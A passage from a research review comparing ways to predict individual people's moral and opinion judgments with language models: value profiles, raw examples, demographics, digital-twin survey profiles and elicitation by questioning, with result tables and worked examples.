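A model playing Nora might mention her night shifts and her late mother, and sound like her to her friends, but then excuse a lie that she would condemn. Another system might output only "wrong, 70%" and sound nothing like her, yet predict her verdicts better. Researchers can test an imitation by asking whether people recognise her in it, but to test a prediction they need verdicts she has actually given.

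The interview study offers some evidence that a person's way of speaking adds little to prediction. When Park and colleagues replaced the transcripts with bullet-point summaries that kept the facts but not the person's wording, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%. When they instead removed a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell to 67.1%. The model apparently relied on what people said about their lives, and a modest amount of it was enough.

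Many systems that personalise a model aim to change its answers rather than predict the user's. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, measured people's values with a 57-item questionnaire and steered a model's advice towards the values that mattered most to each person. They scored how well the values expressed in the advice matched the person's profile, and they state that their goal "is not to predict user choices". The people who filled in the questionnaire did not judge the scenarios the model advised on. The method's advantage over using demographics is therefore evidence about steering, not about how well a value questionnaire predicts people's verdicts.

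Realistic imitation can even make predictions worse. Suppose the best estimate from everything known about Nora is a 60% chance that she will condemn an act. A model that imitates people's natural variation would answer "wrong" 60% of the time and "acceptable" 40% of the time. It would match her verdict with probability

$$0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.52,$$

while a model that always answered "wrong" would match it with probability 0.60.

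The same conflict arises with ratings on a scale. Twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, which Peng and colleagues count as a distortion. This is a serious fault if the twins are meant to represent a population, because it makes the population look more uniform than it is. But a forecaster with weak evidence should stay close to the average. If the best possible forecasts correlate at 0.2 with people's real answers, the forecasts with the smallest squared error vary only a fifth as much as those answers. Twins that varied as much as real people would look more lifelike but predict each person less accurately.

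## Principles and raw examples compared on the same people

Studies of written principles, raw verdicts and personal descriptions have used different people, cases and models, so their scores don't show which method predicts best. Sorensen and colleagues compared the methods directly in their value-profile study. They gave one model each kind of information in turn about the same raters, and measured how well it predicted the raters' other answers.

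### How the comparison worked

The study used two language models. The first read some of a rater's earlier ratings and wrote the value profile, a list of values or beliefs that the rater might hold. Its prompt let it speculate but asked for general beliefs that could apply to other situations. One profile of a person who rated chatbot conversations for toxicity includes "High tolerance for offensive language and behavior" and "Focus on intent rather than impact".

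The second model, the executor, received the profile and a new item and estimated the probability of each possible answer. Sorensen and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small open model, as the executor on half of the raters and tested it on the other half. They trained separate copies to use profiles, the rater's own examples, demographics, or no information about the rater. They repeated this with five random splits of the raters.

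They tried two sizes of Gemma 2 and the stronger Gemini 1.5 Pro as profile writers. They trained none of the three, partly to keep the profiles understandable. A writer trained together with the executor might have drifted towards phrases that help the executor but mean little to a human reader.

The six datasets cover quite different kinds of judgment.

| Dataset | What the raters judged | Possible answers | Raters | Ratings |
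|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | Questions in a US opinion survey | 2 to 6 | 10,000 | 731,000 |
| Hatespeech-Kumar | Whether a text was hateful | 2 | 864 | 37,000 |
| DICES | Whether a chatbot conversation was toxic | 3 | 160 | 65,000 |
| ValuePrism | Whether an action was moral | 3 | 4,500 (not people) | 199,000 |
| Habermas | Opinion questions in the UK | 7 | 259 | 3,100 |
| PRISM | Which of two chatbot answers was better | 2 | 1,400 | 8,000 |

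### What each kind of information was worth

The next table gives accuracy on the held-out ratings, with log loss in brackets. Gemini generated the profiles. The last column shows results with the largest number of examples the researchers tried, which was 32 for most of the large datasets, 16 for DICES and 8 for the two small ones.

| Dataset | No information | Demographics | Value profile | Examples |
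|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | 52.0% (0.987) | 61.0% (0.859) | 60.3% (0.870) | 62.3% (0.829) |
| Hatespeech-Kumar | 70.5% (0.569) | 70.7% (0.565) | 74.8% (0.509) | 76.3% (0.489) |
| DICES | 71.8% (0.668) | 71.6% (0.667) | 75.7% (0.594) | 77.0% (0.563) |
| ValuePrism | 59.2% (0.852) | – | 77.3% (0.566) | 77.9% (0.547) |
| Habermas | 24.8% (1.838) | 25.3% (1.822) | 25.8% (1.817) | 27.9% (1.797) |
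| PRISM | 56.6% (0.684) | 58.6% (0.679) | 60.4% (0.665) | 58.0% (0.676) |

On the four large datasets, examples predicted best, and profiles were fairly close behind. Demographics were nearly useless for hate speech and toxicity, but they did slightly better than profiles on the US opinion survey, where knowing only a person's political ideology raised accuracy from 52.0% to 59.2%. There, a profile and demographics together predicted as well as 32 examples, both with a log loss of 0.829. The results for the two small datasets are noisy, and Sorensen and colleagues draw their conclusions mainly from the large ones.

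To measure how much a profile loses, they divided the predictive information in the profiles by the predictive information in the examples. With $L$ for log loss, the ratio is

$$\frac{L_{\text{none}} - L_{\text{profile}}}{L_{\text{none}} - L_{\text{examples}}}.$$

Suppose the log loss is 0.60 without any information about the rater, 0.50 with her examples and 0.52 with a profile. The examples lower it by 0.10 and the profile by 0.08, so the profile keeps 80% of the information. It would also keep 80% if the three losses were 0.600, 0.590 and 0.592, but then neither the examples nor the profile would help much. Gemini's profiles kept 71% on DICES, 74% on OpinionQA, 76% on hate speech and 94% on ValuePrism. On PRISM the ratio was 220%, mainly because the examples lowered the loss by only 0.009, so small random differences could change the ratio greatly.

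The ratios probably overstate how well profiles do against raw examples for people who rated a lot. The profile writer read all the ratings available to it, while the executor saw at most 32 examples, or 16 on DICES. The DICES raters gave about 400 ratings each, so the writer would have read roughly 200 of them on average. The 71% therefore comes from comparing a summary of many ratings with a small sample of them. It would probably have been lower if the profile had been written from the same 16 ratings.

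Gemini's profiles predicted exactly as well as eight raw examples on OpinionQA, as well as between four and eight on hate speech and toxicity, and as well as about 16 on ValuePrism. If moral verdicts behaved like the ratings in the first three datasets, Nora's twelve raw verdicts would predict better than a profile, and a profile written from only those twelve might do worse than Gemini's profiles did. On all four large datasets, eight examples gave between 74% and 87% of the gain from the largest number of examples.

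The quality of a profile also depended heavily on which model wrote it. On hate speech, the smaller Gemma model's profiles kept 18% of the information and the larger one's kept 33%. On DICES, profiles written by either Gemma model made predictions worse than they were with no information. Gemini 1.5 Pro dates from 2024, so newer models may write better profiles.

### What the profiles captured

A profile can predict a person's judgments well even if it contains little specific to that person. Sorensen and colleagues tested how well a few shared profiles could replace individual ones. They took 100 profiles at random and searched for the set of two, four or eight that best predicted the training raters' ratings when each rater was matched to the profile in the set that fitted her best. They then gave each new rater the shared profile that best fitted her earlier ratings.

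On DICES, eight shared profiles predicted better than individual ones, with a log loss of 0.570 against 0.594. Two shared profiles still kept 60% of the information in the examples, and they differed mainly in how sensitive the rater was to toxic language in general. On OpinionQA, eight shared profiles did about as well as individual ones. With only two, one group contained mostly self-described liberals and the other almost only conservatives, although the profile writer had received no demographic facts. Much of the information in the profiles on these datasets was therefore about the broad type of person.

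On hate speech, by contrast, eight shared profiles kept 46% of the information and individual profiles kept 76%, so the individual ones must have contained more specific facts about what each rater found hateful. We don't know which pattern Nora's moral verdicts would follow. A profile that records only that she is stricter than most people may improve many predictions, but it won't explain why she thinks it's fine to praise a bad haircut but condemns taking a false sick day.

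The profiles should also make sense to a reader. In the matching test described in the first section, Gemini had to match two profiles to the forecasts they had led to. In one example, the item was a decision not to get a vaccine. One profile put the collective good above individual needs, which fits the forecast that gave a 94% chance of "immoral". The other stressed individual liberty, which fits the forecast that gave a 92% chance of "moral".

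Gemini matched 96.3% of pairs correctly on hate speech, 91.7% on ValuePrism and 80.0% on PRISM, the hardest dataset. These scores make it unlikely that the executor had learned a hidden code in the profiles. But Gemini had written the profiles, so it may have found them easier to interpret than Nora would.

### The moral dataset has no human judges

Sorensen and colleagues label only one of the six datasets, ValuePrism, as moral judgments. *Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the dataset, which started from 31,000 short situations that people had typed into the online demo of Delphi, an AI system that gives moral judgments. For each situation, GPT-4 listed the values, rights and duties that seemed relevant and labelled each as supporting the action, opposing it, or either depending on the context. For "telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings", for example,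 honesty opposes the action and the friend's well-being supports it.

The value-profile study then treated each value, right or duty as a rater. For example, the "honesty" rater's ratings are GPT-4's labels for honesty across many situations. To predict a held-out rating, the executor must infer from the other ratings that the rater represents honesty, then judge whether honesty supports the new action.

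Three annotators reviewed each item in a 10% sample of GPT-4's output, and all three accepted 91% of the values, rights and duties and 87% of the labels. Separately, 613 people from varied backgrounds said whether they agreed with the values listed for 100 situations, and their answers did not differ significantly between demographic groups. These checks show that GPT-4's labels are mostly plausible. But the annotators were reviewing GPT-4's work, and the dataset doesn't record how any one of them would judge a series of actions.

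A rater of this kind is much easier to describe than a person, because a word or short phrase describes it fully. Given that phrase, the executor reached an accuracy of 80.1% and a log loss of 0.493, better than the 77.9% and 0.547 it reached with 32 examples. Gemini's profiles kept 94% of the information on this dataset, which is unsurprising because the writer only had to find one idea and put it into words.

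Each rater in ValuePrism also represents a single value, so its judgments never involve a conflict between values. Honesty opposes the lie and the friend's well-being supports it, but these are separate raters. Omar holds both "keep promises" and "prevent serious harm", and the difficult part of predicting his judgments is knowing which principle he puts first when they conflict. The ValuePrism results support the claim that a language model can infer one principle from its applications and apply it to new cases, but they provide no evidence about how well a profile captures one person's priorities among several principles.

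The study's evidence about real people comes from their opinions, ratings of offensive texts and chat preferences. Calling a text hateful is partly a moral judgment, and ratings differ from person to person. But hate-speech raters judge texts, not people's conduct, so we can't assume that the 76% would carry over to verdicts like Nora's.

### Why examples helped here and hardly helped with kidneys

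Dickerson and colleagues got a very different result when they put 20 of a person's kidney decisions in a prompt. Some language models improved and others got worse. Small models fitted to the same 20 decisions predicted much better, so the decisions contained useful information that the language models failed to use.

One likely reason is that the models were trained differently. The executor in the value-profile study was trained on other people's ratings, from about 80 raters on DICES to about 5,000 on OpinionQA, so it could learn how a rater's earlier answers relate to her later ones and how confident to be. Dickerson and colleagues prompted models that had no such training. They also fine-tuned other models, but gave those models no information about who was deciding. Sorensen and Choi's competition entry, in which a rater's own examples were crucial, also used a model trained to learn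 from examples.

Sorensen and colleagues also tested executors that had not been trained on the dataset in question. These were less accurate than the trained executor, and their probabilities were less reliable. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma was usually more accurate than the base model, but the base model had a lower log loss on four of the six datasets. For each dataset, the researchers also averaged the weights of executors trained on the other five. The averaged model's log loss was equal to or lower than the base model's on every dataset, so some of the skill seems to carry over to new tasks. These tests used profiles, so they don't show how much examples would have helped an untrained executor.

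*Taking a SEAT* (2025) also found that including more of an annotator's examples generally did not improve predictions of which values that annotator would see in a written justification. The researchers suspect their method of choosing examples, which picked those most similar to the new text. Ten near-identical examples may teach a model little more than one. The value-profile study instead chose examples at random from the rater's ratings.

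The type of case could also explain the difference. A few ratings can show that someone tolerates swearing or votes conservative, and a language model can already infer what tends to follow from facts like these. In the kidney task, people mostly have the same leanings but weigh the features differently, so a model has to estimate trade-offs, such as how many years of age offset one extra drink a day. Language models may do this poorly even with training.

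The choice of score can't explain much, because examples in the value-profile study both lowered log loss and raised accuracy. Accuracy rose 5 to 10 points on the three large datasets with human raters.

Neither study tested whether the earlier failure came from a lack of training or from the kind of case. To find out, a researcher could fine-tune two copies of a model on some people's kidney decisions, one with 20 of the person's own decisions in each prompt and one without, and test both on new people. If the copy with examples predicted clearly better, the lack of training would explain most of the earlier failure. Otherwise, the trade-offs themselves would be the likelier cause. Everyday moral cases may involve both things that are easy to learn from examples and things that are hard to learn. Nora's general strictness should be easy to pick up, while how she weighs honesty against kindness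 may be much harder.

### When a short profile beats the full record

In the value-profile study, turning examples into text lost information on every large dataset. But two survey studies from 2026 found that a well-organised text could predict better than the full record. Both used the data behind *Twin-2K-500* (2025), in which about 2,000 people answered some 500 survey questions. Researchers test digital twins, which are models meant to imitate each person, on that person's answers to 17 other tasks. Most of these tasks are experiments on errors of reasoning, and one asks whether people would buy each of 40 products at a given price, so this evidence is only indirectly about moral judgment.

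In the first tests on these data, GPT-4.1 mini predicted 71.7% of answers correctly from the full text of a person's record and 68.0% from a written summary. Missing details can explain only some of that loss, because adding the summary to a complete, structured version of the record lowered accuracy from 70.5% to 67.9%. Summaries of interviews did better in the study by Park and colleagues, where they lowered the model's accuracy by less than a point.

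Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026) organised the summary more carefully in *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*. A language model turned each person's record into a three-part profile: who the person is and what she believes, how she makes decisions, and what she values. The last part included her budget, her attitude to risk and her earlier answers about what she would pay for things. GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 mini then predicted 100 people's answers from either the profile or the full record.

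The profile raised accuracy by 1.27 percentage points for nano and 1.19 for mini. Each person had 120 scored answers, so this is about one and a half more correct predictions per person. The researchers checked several explanations:

- A free-form profile of the same length, written by the same model, did worse than the organised one by 1.05 points for nano. For mini the gap was 0.57 points, which could be chance. So a shorter text alone did not produce the whole gain.
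- Deleting the headings made no significant difference, and neither did allowing the profile writer to speculate more freely.
- Adding the part about what the person values to the other two parts raised accuracy by 1.44 points for nano and 1.22 for mini. Adding the part about how she makes decisions did little.

The improvement came largely from the purchase questions, which made up 40 of the 120 scored answers. When the researchers gave each of the 17 tasks equal weight, the profile's advantage over the full record remained significant only for mini. Adding the part about values improved purchase predictions but lowered accuracy by 7 and 11 points on two questions about sunk costs, which test whether people stick with something because they have already paid for it. An organised profile can therefore improve predictions on questions close to its contents and worsen them on others.

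Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026), in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, used far less of each person's record and predicted only the purchases. Their system proposed several traits that might matter for shopping and kept the two that improved predictions for 20 people and 20 products, which were restraint in spending and a taste for distinctive brands. Each person's profile contained just seven of her survey answers and a written rule for using them. Under this rule, for example, someone who holds back on spending should be less likely to buy an expensive product, especially one she doesn't need.

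The researchers tested this on 30 other people and 20 other products, using answers the same people had given in two separate surveys. With the full record, GPT-5.4 nano correctly predicted 57.3% of the answers in the first survey and 55.8% in the second. With the short profile of seven answers and the rule, it predicted 62.3% and 62.6%. Three other models with the full record, including the larger GPT-5.4, scored between 58.6% and 60.8%, not significantly different from nano with the short profile. All these scores are far below the 85.0% of answers that people repeated from one survey to the next.

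Some of the improvement may have nothing to do with the individual. The written rule is the same for everyone, and the system selected it for how well it predicted other people's purchases, so it may have taught the model how shoppers behave in general. Deng and colleagues did not test the model with the rule and another person's answers, but they ran a similar check on a decision tree fitted to the same two traits and some facts about the products. The tree predicted 68.5% of the answers with each person's own trait scores and 65.2% when the researchers shuffled the scores between people, so the personal scores added about 3 percentage points. Even with the wrong person's scores, the tree did better than the language model with the right ones.

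When the researchers tried the same approach on the reasoning tasks, none of the nine traits gave a detectable gain over a model without personal information. They suggest that purchases may be easier to summarise because purchases depend on a few stable traits.

### How losing information can improve a prediction

A real predictor can do better with a summary than with the full record it came from, because it doesn't use everything it receives. An ideal reader would always do at least as well with the full record, since she could write the summary herself.

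Suppose a perfect reader of Nora's 500 survey answers could lower the log loss by 0.30, but a particular model achieves only a fifth of that, 0.06, because most of the answers are irrelevant to the question. A good profile might keep only half of the information, so a perfect reader could lower the log loss by 0.15. If the profile states the relevant facts plainly enough for the model to use 60% of that information, the model lowers the log loss by 0.09, which is better than it did with the full set of answers.

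This also helps to reconcile the survey studies with the value-profile study. Sorensen and colleagues trained their executor to use examples and gave it at most 32, all from the same task as the question, so it had less to gain from a summary. The digital twins had no training on other people's answers and received hundreds of answers on many subjects, so they had more to gain from a summary that selected the relevant ones. Even then, the summary sometimes made predictions worse, as in the early *Twin-2K-500* tests.

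The profile writer can also add knowledge of its own. A strong model may infer from a few answers that someone is thrifty, then write down how thrifty people usually behave. This can help a weaker executor, but it brings in common opinion about thrifty people, which may be wrong about this person. For moral verdicts, the majority prior could also enter Nora's profile this way.

Nora's record has only twelve verdicts, few enough for a model to keep track of, so the argument for compressing them into principles is weak. It would be stronger if an assistant had collected thousands of her judgments over several years and had to predict one about a quarrel with her sister. But the assistant might do as well by selecting her most relevant verdicts and leaving them unchanged. Deng and colleagues did something close to this with their seven answers, and their study doesn't separate the effect of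 the selection from the effect of the written rule.

### Asking people instead of summarising their answers

These profiles all come from answers that people gave for some other purpose, but a model could also ask a person directly what she thinks. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 question people for up to five minutes and then predict their answers to new questions. They recruited 388 people for three subjects. The moral one was when, if ever, it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and the others were which online articles a person would want to read and which email addresses a website should accept.

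GPT-4 questioned people in one of three ways. It invented borderline cases for them to judge, asked general yes-or-no questions, or asked open questions. People could answer at any length and often gave reasons. One participant, asked about stealing bread from a large corporation that wouldn't notice the loss, thought it would be fine if it was done to feed a family, but not to get back at the corporation. A verdict of "acceptable" alone would have hidden that distinction. Omar's answer about the epileptic driver could be just as informative if he explained it.

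The researchers scored GPT-4 by comparing the probability it gave to each person's real answer with the probability it gave before any conversation. On the bread questions, all three ways of questioning improved the predictions significantly. People also disagreed enough for personal information to matter. Averaged over all three topics, their answers varied about as much as if every question had split them 77 to 23.

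The evidence is weaker on whether questioning beats other ways of getting the information. Some participants instead wrote a short paragraph about their views, which GPT-4 used to predict their answers. Yes-or-no questions gave better predictions than these paragraphs in all three subjects, but with only 20 to 30 people per method, the difference on moral questions could have been chance. The study compared questioning with ordinary labelled examples only for articles, where open questions did significantly better. It had no ready-made pool of moral cases for people to label. The study is an early sign that conversation can produce useful moral information, but it gives little evidence on whether Nora's own account of her values would predict better than her twelve verdicts.

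Li and colleagues also tried replacing the human participants with GPT-4 playing invented people. GPT-4 imitated real people's answers well for articles and email addresses but not for the moral questions, so simulated participants may be a poor way to test methods for predicting moral verdicts.

People's own statements can also mislead a model. For email addresses, predictions were slightly worse with the written paragraphs than with no information. The difference may be due to chance, but some participants did describe rules they didn't follow. One wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" and later accepted one ending in ".edu". Similarly, Nora might write that jumping a queue is always wrong, although she excused the passenger who was about to miss a flight. A model with only her paragraph would predict the wrong verdict for the next late traveller, while a model that also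 had her verdicts could detect the exception and ask her about it.
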